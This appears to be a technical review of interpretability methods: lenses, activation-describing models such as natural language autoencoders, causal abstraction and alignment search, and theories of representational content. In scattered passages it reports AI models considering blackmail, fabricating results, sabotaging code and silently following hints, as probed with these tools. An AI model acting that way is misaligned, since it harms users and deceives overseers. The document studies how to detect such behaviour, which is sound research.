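All of these lenses are limited to the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token for Claude, so the J-lens shows only "black". The limits also differ between models. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does this mean", which appears when the model reads an ambiguous sentence. An English-only vocabulary might have no token for the same state.

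Even with a larger vocabulary, a list of words would not show how the concepts relate to one another. The words "dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" separately, although the model may represent them as parts of a single fact. A list also cannot express negation, or whether the model believes something, imagines it or intends to bring it about. In their examples, "fake" appears when Claude suspects that a scenario is staged, when it reads search results that someone has fabricated, and when it is about to fabricate a result itself. A researcher has to work out from the context what is fake and who is responsible.

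Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, then averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages. After a statistical correction, this gives a direction for each word, including words such as "photosynthesis" that span several tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the steps leading to it. For the oracle lens, they trained a model to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. In the blackmail scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing", which makes clear who is to be blackmailed and how.

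### Describing activations in sentences

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to interpret its own activations, without further training. The researcher runs the model on one text, saves an activation, and inserts it at a placeholder word in a second prompt. If the second prompt asks for a description of the placeholder, the model's continuation describes what the activation represents. The model was not trained to interpret inserted activations, so the results depend on how well it can do this without training.

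Later methods train the describing model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training is substantially more effective.

| Method | Input to the describing model | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | An activation inserted into a prompt | None |
| LatentQA | An activation and a question about it | Correct answers, known from the text that produced the activation |
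| Activation oracles | An activation and a question about it | As for LatentQA, plus reconstructing the surrounding text |
| Natural language autoencoders | An activation and a fixed request to describe it | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description |

If the text that produced an activation includes an instruction to speak like a pirate, for example, LatentQA trains the describing model to answer "like a pirate" when asked how the assistant will speak. Karvonen and colleagues called models of this kind "activation oracles" in 2025, and found that also training them to reconstruct text improved their answers. Researchers measure the models' success by their accuracy on questions with known answers. The main limitation is that researchers can only train on such questions, but would most like to ask about things they don't know, such as whether a model suspects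 that it is being tested.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the need for correct answers. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the error

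$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Because the error has no derivative with respect to the choice of words, the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text preceding each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. By comparison, the oracle lens explained 31 percent of a rescaled measure of variance.

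### Invented details

A description can be false and still get a high reconstruction score. Suppose an activation encodes that a text concerns a certain medieval dynasty, but not which king it mentions. A description that names a king may still lead the reconstructor to almost the right activation, because the name suggests the dynasty. The false detail then reduces the verbaliser's reward little or not at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions were often right about the theme of a text but wrong about specifics, such as which king the text mentioned.

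The training objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which an odd phrase stood for an unrelated property. Starting from summaries and penalising drift away from ordinary language keeps the text readable, but the reconstructor may still interpret it differently from a person. The oracle lens reduces this risk by fixing its reconstructor in advance, so that it cannot adapt to what the describing model writes.

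Researchers can easily detect false claims about what a document says by checking them against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Claims about the model's own suspicions or plans are harder to check because there is nothing to compare them with.

Editing a description can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of the carrot-and-rabbit couplet, an NLA description of its state mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the line then ended in a way that fitted the edit, usually with "mouse" or "house". This shows that the rabbit in the description corresponded to something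 the model used. It doesn't validate the rest of the description, which also mentioned a white jacket and painting in the summer.

Researchers also test a method by planting something in a model and checking whether the method finds it. When Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction while Claude was reading a question about injected thoughts, Claude reported a thought about lightning. Researchers also train models to have hidden faults. In a model trained to sabotage code, the J-lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests. AI agents equipped with NLAs were better than other agents at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Nanda cautions that such training may make a model focus too much on the narrow subject it was trained on, which would make a planted fault easier to find than a natural one.

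Finding a secret does not show that a method reads a model's internal states if the text already reveals the secret. Anyone who read the emails in the blackmail scenario might think of "leverage" without seeing the activations. Garg's objection to probes, that the input alone may account for their success, therefore applies here too, and the remedy is to compare each method with one that uses only the text. A comment on Nanda's review describes such a test on a Qwen2.5-7B model that silently followed hints. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on new data and one based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the commenter had required in advance. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the lens still gave a weak signal, while several describing models trained for the same task gave the same answer for every input.

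## Testing whether a state plays the role of a variable

A lens or a describing model suggests what one activation represents, while causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the steps a model takes from its input to its answer. A researcher writes these steps down as an algorithm, picks the internal states that should correspond to its variables, and swaps those states between inputs. If the hypothesis is right, each swap changes the model's output exactly as swapping the corresponding variables would change the algorithm's. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adapted this method from a mathematical theory of when one causal system is a simplified version of another.

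### Swapping the first sum

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A person might add $a$ and $b$ first and then add $c$. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher guesses a location $L$ that might hold $a + b$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at $L$.
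3. Run it on the base input again with the saved activation at $L$, and record the output.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. The first sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and $c$ is still 3, so the network should have output 12.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. It uses the same operation as activation patching, but ordinary patching measures how far the output moves towards a known answer. Here the algorithm predicts a particular output for every pair of inputs, and that output can differ from the right answers to both inputs, which are 6 and 15 in the example above.

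One swap is seldom enough to settle what $L$ holds, as the table shows.

| What $L$ holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 13 |
| The whole total | 15 | 16 |

The first source cannot distinguish $a + b$ from $b + c$, but the second can. A convincing test therefore needs many pairs of base and source inputs. Such a test can also rule out contents that a probe can decode but the network does not use. For example, if the output after every swap still reflects the base input's $c$, the network is not using information about $c$ at $L$.

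In the formal version, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons and a function that translates their activations into a value of the variable. The sets may not overlap, and, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) spells out, some neurons may belong to none of them. Write $\tau$ for the whole translation, $N_i(x)$ for the state of the network on input $x$ under an intervention $i$, and $A$ for the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention on the aligned neurons,

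$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

The researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the input and the change first and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result. The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds recursive interchange interventions, in which the value swapped in comes from a run that already contained a swap.

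Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of base-source pairs $(b, s)$, and the subscripts mean that location $L$, or variable $X$, takes the value it has on $s$.

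The first serious application was to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test sentences contained several quantifiers, such as "every" and "not every". The rules that determine the right answer form a tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into sentences. A BERT-based model with 88 percent accuracy partly followed this tree. An LSTM, an older kind of network, was 46 percent accurate and showed no sign of following it.

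### Learning which subspace to swap

There are too many sets of neurons to search through, and the variable may lie along a direction that no set of neurons isolates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". The network rotates the vector of its two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting values and subtracts 1.8. A positive output means "true".

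Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). Swapping P should give "true and true", which is true. The two hidden neurons have activations of 0.60 and 1.28 on the source, and −0.34 and 0.94 on the base. Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false" and the network fails the test. If the researcher instead rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates the result forward again, the sum is 0.08, so the output is "true" and the network passes. The first swap failed because P is spread over both neurons.

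Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training:

1. Choose a layer and token position, a variable of the algorithm, and a number of dimensions $k$ for it.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and work out what the algorithm would output after each swap.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base's activation with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
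4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in training.

The swapped activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1 - m)\circ R\,h_b + m\circ R\,h_s\big)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the first $k$ coordinates. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. An algorithm with several variables gets a separate block of coordinates for each. Grant and colleagues also include a block for activity that has no effect on the behaviour.

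Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The table gives IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, measured on the training pairs. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
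|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair is equal, and whether the second is | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The natural algorithm, which checks both pairs and compares the results, fits layer 1 perfectly, but the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons in that layer scored only 0.60.

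A state can score perfectly for a variable when it only stores the inputs needed to compute that variable. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". One variable of their algorithm was whether the first word entails the second, and swapping the subspace learned for this variable gave an IIA of 1.00. They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the words and found it, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers could compute the entailment from them. The same search in the equality network scored 0.51, so the state there represents equality itself rather than just storing the objects.

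### Alpaca and the benchmark

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The researchers also made the number of dimensions trainable, because trying every size would take too long in a model this large. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price was within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

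| Algorithm | Variables swapped | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | About 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Both boundaries | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | About 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as one interval | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |

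The two boundary algorithms fit as well as the model's own accuracy allows, and the other two fit clearly worse. Both boundary algorithms can fit without contradiction because the second only adds a variable to the first. Wu and colleagues also report that the alignment holds when the inputs and instructions change.

However, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million trainable parameters, so some of the fit may come from training the rotation rather than from the network. Comparing it with a random rotation does not test this, because the random rotation is untrained. Geiger and colleagues had run a more relevant control, in which they trained rotations on networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search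 can find.

The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding the part of an activation that plays the role of each variable in a fixed algorithm. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best and that SAE features did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it is trained on swaps like those used for scoring.

The algorithm for adding two-digit numbers computes the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and whether to carry a one. Swapping the carry from "18 + 11" into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 percent of such sums right, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Parasite Features* that DAS found no rotation that aligned the model with the carry variable. The model may not use a carry, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. Researchers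 would like to use more flexible maps to decide between these explanations, but critics have attacked that flexibility.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose, for example, that a layer's activation is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 when a sentence is about a woman and −1 when it is about a man, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, although later layers would switch the pronoun from "he" to "she" if it reached 1. The model produces the correct pronoun through a route outside this layer.

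Swapping along a single direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

If the base is (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0) and the direction is the diagonal $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, then the source's component along $v$ is 0.71 and the base's is −0.71. The swap therefore adds $1.41v$, or (1, 1), to the base.

| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
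| The first number | (1, 0) | Still "he" |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | Still "he" |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | Still "he" |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | "She" |

Swapping along the diagonal measures how the inputs differ in the first number and adds part of that difference to the second. DAS would find this direction, because training rewards any rotation that changes the output as required. The researcher would then conclude that the layer represents gender, which is true, and that the model uses this representation to choose the pronoun, which is false. In this example, swapping the whole activation exposes the error, since a larger swap should not have less effect than a smaller one it contains. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and it lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits as one that patching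 studies rely on.

Makelov and colleagues had considered such subspaces unfaithful because they use the model's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a good representation can lie partly in the null space. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) For example, suppose the layer writes (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men, and the next layer reads only the second number. The diagonal is the natural description of the gender direction, and it is not illusory even though later layers ignore half of it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

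The reply is right that the null space is a poor criterion, but the two examples differ. In the second, swapping only the number that later layers read changes the pronoun. In the first, swapping the corresponding number has no effect, because it never varies on its own. The concern about dormant pathways therefore still applies, but more narrowly. A swap misleads when it connects two directions that the model itself does not connect.

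### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even without illusions, several explanations may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's two main strategies on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One strategy finds a circuit and then interprets its parts, as in the work on name completion. The other starts with an algorithm and searches the network for its variables, as in causal abstraction.

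One of their networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted the explanations that were perfect by the field's own criteria:

- 85 different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.
- Starting from algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings onto the network with an IIA of 1 for every variable.

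The counts increased with the size of the network, so the problem is not peculiar to tiny ones.

Some of the interpretations come from different choices of the cut-off above which a neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. The neurons that receive its output rule out some cut-offs, but often not all. Other interpretations might differ only in whether a high activation stands for true or for false, and few people would call those rival explanations. The counts therefore depend on how different two explanations must be to count separately.

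Genuinely different algorithms can also pass the same test. Suppose the network that adds three numbers keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate neurons and sums them at the end. Replacing the values of the first two neurons with those from another input has exactly the effect of replacing $a + b$, so the algorithm $(a + b) + c$ passes with an IIA of 1. The algorithm $a + (b + c)$ passes as well, because replacing the values of the last two neurons has exactly the effect of replacing $b + c$. But the network computes neither partial sum. A high IIA alone doesn't reveal this, but the test that Geiger and colleagues applied to BERT would, because it checks whether the subspace contains the separate numbers.

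### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. An alignment map can be any function that turns activations into new coordinates and can be reversed. If researchers allow all such maps, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The assumptions are:

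- The number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the map can work as a lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so the map can depend on exactly which base and source are used. The swap creates a combination of coordinates, and the reverse map can send this combination to any activation that produces the output the algorithm specifies, which always exists by the third assumption. The map then contains the answers, and the network only reads them out. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

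A milder case shows that the map need not be a giant table. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider two systems for the task with two pairs of objects. One stores whether each pair is equal and compares the results. The other stores whether the first pair is equal, along with the final answer. A reversible function converts the second system's states into the first's, because the first equality and the answer together determine the second equality. If a researcher uses this function to swap the first equality in the second system, the stored answer changes too. The output then agrees with the algorithm that compares two equalities, even though this system never compares them after the swap. If true and false are coded as 1 and −1, the function multiplies the two stored values to get the second equality, which a rotation cannot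 do.

Geiger and colleagues connect such questions to an older debate in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, even a rock runs nearly any program. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and the theorem shows that the requirement is still too weak if the mapping can define the parts arbitrarily.

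Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on real networks. On the equality task, they reproduced the earlier finding that rotations work in early layers but fail in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still achieved an IIA above 80 percent.

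They also used the name-completion task, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all the models, and the maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot complete the sentence with the right name until the swap is made, so the map must be supplying the ability. These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

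Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They may miss variables that a model stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow every map, a perfect score is no evidence that a state plays the role of the variable. They can respond in four ways, some of which work better than others.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to use only rotations or other linear maps, and the same experiments partly support this. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which begins to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps, a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps approached a perfect score only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as they should if they measure the model's mechanism. But even linear maps sometimes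 scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

The 2026 paper on parasite features shows that linear maps have their own problem. They can create a parasite feature, which looks like a variable of the model but exists only because of the alignment map. This happens when the map connects two directions in the model's activations, even if the model does not connect them. One is a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and the other is a steering direction, which changes the output when an experimenter moves along it. Makelov's illusion is a special case. In general, the discriminative direction may carry information that the model uses elsewhere, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

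General linear maps make such connections more easily than rotations do. With a rotation, a one-dimensional swap reads the difference between base and source along the same direction $v$ in which it writes the change. With any invertible linear map, the two can differ:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1$$

Let the first number again be a person's gender, −1 or 1, and suppose the second determines whether the model uses a singular or plural verb. With a rotation, the swap can change the second number by at most half the difference in the first, which is 1 here. But with $r = (1, 0.1)$ and $w = (0, 10)$, the swapped value depends almost entirely on gender, and the swap changes only the second number, by 20. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make this connection if each group of inputs is compact enough and far enough from the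 other. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

To demonstrate this, they chose an absurd hypothesis, that a model uses plural verbs after feminine subjects, as in "The woman next to the counter are", which no competent model of English does. Their maps applied a rotation and then a linear map to two of the coordinates, which made them only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1B, swapping the learned variable between "man" and "woman" strongly changed the model's preference between "is" and "are". Pure rotations also had some effect, but it was less consistent.

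The slightly more flexible maps also succeeded where rotations had failed on the benchmark, with the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. On the usual criteria, this would count as finding the missing variable. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that it is a parasite feature:

- They placed activations at many points in the learned two-dimensional plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other diagonal, at right angles to it.
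- Removing the plane from the model's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes left it at 99.1 percent.
- They could connect the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which makes no sense if the signal is the carry.

Self-repair might explain the small effect of removal, as they acknowledge, so the first and third reasons are stronger evidence. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on subject-verb number agreement, a relation that the model does use. There, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output, and singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The model may still represent the carry non-linearly, but the failure of rotations on the benchmark was more informative than the later success.

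### New inputs and simpler maps

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. In one 2025 experiment on name completion, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and IIA was low. Requiring maps to work on new kinds of input therefore eliminates at least some spurious alignments. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because non-linear maps passed that test even on random networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that generalisation and prediction are the right setting for deciding which mappings to allow.

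Testing generalisation is less useful for detecting parasite features. The map from gender to verbs worked on held-out sentences, and there is no reason to expect it to fail on unfamiliar ones. Any new subject that the model represents as feminine will fall on the same side of the discriminative direction, and the map will turn this into a plural verb. The map relies on two real regularities in the model and is wrong only in linking them.

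Preferring simpler maps raises the same problem as choosing between simple and flexible probes. Sutter and colleagues review the remedies proposed for probes, such as control tasks and complexity penalties, and conclude that researchers never agreed on a solution. A researcher who finds an IIA of 90 percent with a rotation and 98 percent with a small non-linear map has no principled way to decide whether the 8-point gain justifies the added complexity.

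Measuring how complex a map must be is more useful than setting a fixed limit on its complexity. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers could not align the algorithm with the untrained network but reached a perfect score later in training. The least complex map that works became simpler as the model learned the task. Reporting scores across levels of map complexity, for both the trained model and an untrained copy, is therefore more informative than reporting a single score. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn the intuition behind such comparisons into a formal argument for linear representations.

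### Accepting several explanations

The remaining reply is that an explanation need not be unique, a possibility that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* itself raises. Whether uniqueness matters depends on the purpose, as with the choice of units. Several explanations may serve equally well for prediction and control, but understanding what the model really does requires stricter criteria than the current ones.

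This is clearly the right attitude toward some of the surplus. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups alignments that lead to the same interpretation, so a hundred mappings of one algorithm onto one network would count once. It also points out that a trivial abstraction always exists, in which effectively one variable does all the computation and the others are held constant. It is therefore easy for an algorithm to fit the network, and an algorithm that still fits with more variables is more informative.

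Accepting more than one explanation is harder to justify when the explanations differ on something that matters. The algorithms $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ give the same totals, and each passes its own tests. But a researcher may want to know whether a model computes an intermediate result before it answers, such as whether a request is harmful. In that case, an explanation that includes the intermediate result is not interchangeable with one that leaves it out.

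Failed swaps can help researchers choose between accounts if they examine the failures individually. An IIA of 80 percent might mean that swaps fail without any pattern, or that the algorithm describes the model well on some inputs and badly on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities. It takes the inputs that the model gets right, finds an alignment, and sorts the inputs into groups within which swaps succeed. It then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Inputs outside the group that the algorithm describes well show where the algorithm needs changing, and on a toy logic task, repeating the procedure led to better algorithms. The method works with full activation patches as well as with DAS. However, it relies on failed swaps to improve a hypothesis, and swaps that use a parasite feature can succeed on every input tested.

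## What makes a state represent one thing and not another

Swapping a state between inputs can show what role it plays in a computation, but not what it represents. The swaps in the Dallas example showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its "Texas" features to look up a capital, but the "Texas" label could still be wrong, since the features might represent the word "Texas" or the kind of text that mentions Texas, rather than the place.

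To choose between these candidates, an experimenter needs cases in which they come apart.

| Candidates | Experiment | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, or the word "Texas" | Ask how many letters are in the name of Texas, a town in Queensland, Australia. Replace any active "Texas" features with "California" ones. | If the features represent the word, the answer should change from 5 to 10. If they represent the US state, it should stay at 5. |
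| The word "Texas", or texts that mention Texas | Compare a random list of words that includes "Texas" with a passage about Austin, ranches and oil that never names the state. | Features for the word should be active on the list. Features for the kind of text should be active on the passage. |
| Texas, or texts that mention Texas | Find facts about Texas that most texts get wrong. Move the activations closer to the facts or closer to the texts, and compare the effects on performance. | This depends on what counts as good performance. |

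The Dallas prompt did not contain the word "Texas", so the features do not just detect that word in the input. But the model might have retrieved the word internally before answering, and a prompt about the Australian town would help to show whether it did. It is harder to tell whether the features represent Texas or what texts say about it. Most such texts are accurate, so a state that tracks the texts will nearly always track the facts too. Where the texts and the facts differ, someone has to decide whether the model is right or wrong. Philosophers have proposed several theories of content that bear on this.

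### Information

The simplest theories start from correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Similarly, a state carries information about Texas if it is active more often when Texas is the topic, which a probe can establish. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if carrying information were enough for representation, there would be no special obstacle to language models representing the world.

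A state carries information about many things at once. Suppose half of a set of prompts concern Texas, and some features are active on exactly those prompts. The features then carry 1 bit of information about the topic. If the word "Texas" occurs in 90 percent of the Texas prompts and 10 percent of the others, the features also carry about 0.53 bits about whether the word occurs. A rule that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about would make every state represent text. Texas can affect a text-only model's activations only through the text the model reads, so by the data processing inequality, the activations cannot carry more information about Texas than about the text.

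The philosopher Jerry Fodor described a related difficulty, the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. If a horse in poor light triggers the same brain state as a dog, we need to explain why that state represents dogs rather than dogs or horses in poor light. Similarly, suppose the Texas features are also active on a question about Texarkana, Arkansas, and the model answers "Austin". If the features represent "Texas or Texarkana", they were correct, even though their activation looks like a mistake.

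In Fred Dretske's theory of information, a state cannot carry the information that a city is in Texas unless the city is in Texas, so information alone cannot explain how a state misrepresents. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. On this view, an experimenter needs evidence of how the state acquired that function as well as evidence of a correlation.

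### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea also base content on function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. A state's function likewise depends on its history of selection or learning, and the state misrepresents when it occurs without the thing it has the function of representing.

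These theories can still disagree about content. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, and flies are nutritious. The brain state that triggers the snap might represent a small, dark, moving thing, a fly, or food. A frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. All three interpretations predict this, and they differ only on whether the frog has made a mistake.

Neander emphasises the systems that produce the frog's state. These respond to size, darkness and movement, so on her account the state represents a small dark moving thing. Millikan emphasises the systems that use the state. Snapping benefits the frog only if it catches food, so on her account the state represents food. For Shea, the content depends on which property of the things frogs snapped at explains why frogs kept the disposition to snap. Being a fly or being nutritious explains this, but being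 small and black does not.

Biologists could in principle breed frogs for many generations among dark moving specks that were nutritious but were not flies. If the frogs' disposition to snap at such specks persisted, the specks' nutritional value would explain it better than the presence of flies. But the experiment would not settle the disagreement between Neander and Millikan, who can agree about all the causes and still disagree about which of them determine content.

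The same disagreement arises over the Texas features. Earlier layers respond to words, so a theory like Neander's favours textual content. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the content depends on what later layers need to succeed, and therefore on what counts as success for a language model.

### Training as selection

Shea holds that learning from feedback can create functions, as natural selection can. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this idea to two stages of training. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicted the next token, without penalizing a continuation for being false. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare answers by criteria such as honesty, and a second network trained on their preferences scores the model's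 outputs. Williams concludes that pre-training gives a model the task of producing probable text, whereas human feedback can give it the task of producing appropriate answers, including true ones.

Suppose Texas moved its capital from Austin to Waco and hardly anyone had heard. (Williams's example moves Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków.) A model that still answered "Austin" would be right about what people write but wrong about the capital. Its activations would be the same as before the move, so no experiment on them could show which standard applies. On this theory, a researcher has to find out how developers trained the model to know which one does.

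Even a model that has only been pre-trained might represent Texas itself as a step towards predicting text. For example, when imitating someone who knows little geography, it might first work out the true capital and then choose a wrong one. An experimenter could look for features of the true capital and test whether the model needs them to produce the wrong answer. But "Austin" is also what most people would write, so the experiment would have to use facts that most texts get wrong.

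There are several objections to treating training as the source of function:

- **Stages of training.** Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also creates functions. If the Texas features formed in pre-training and tuning hardly changed them, it seems odd that they should acquire a new content. A defender could reply that tuning preserved them because they helped to produce true answers.
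- **Approval instead of truth.** A false answer that convinces the reviewers earns the same reward as a true one. Researchers could retrain a model with feedback that is consistently wrong about Texas. If it learned the false answers, approval would be the immediate cause of what it learned. In ordinary training, though, truth might still explain much of the approval.
- **Systems without a history.** Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of a person, Swampman. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts the awkward result that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. They could acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback. A network whose random initial weights happened to match Haiku's would be in the same position.

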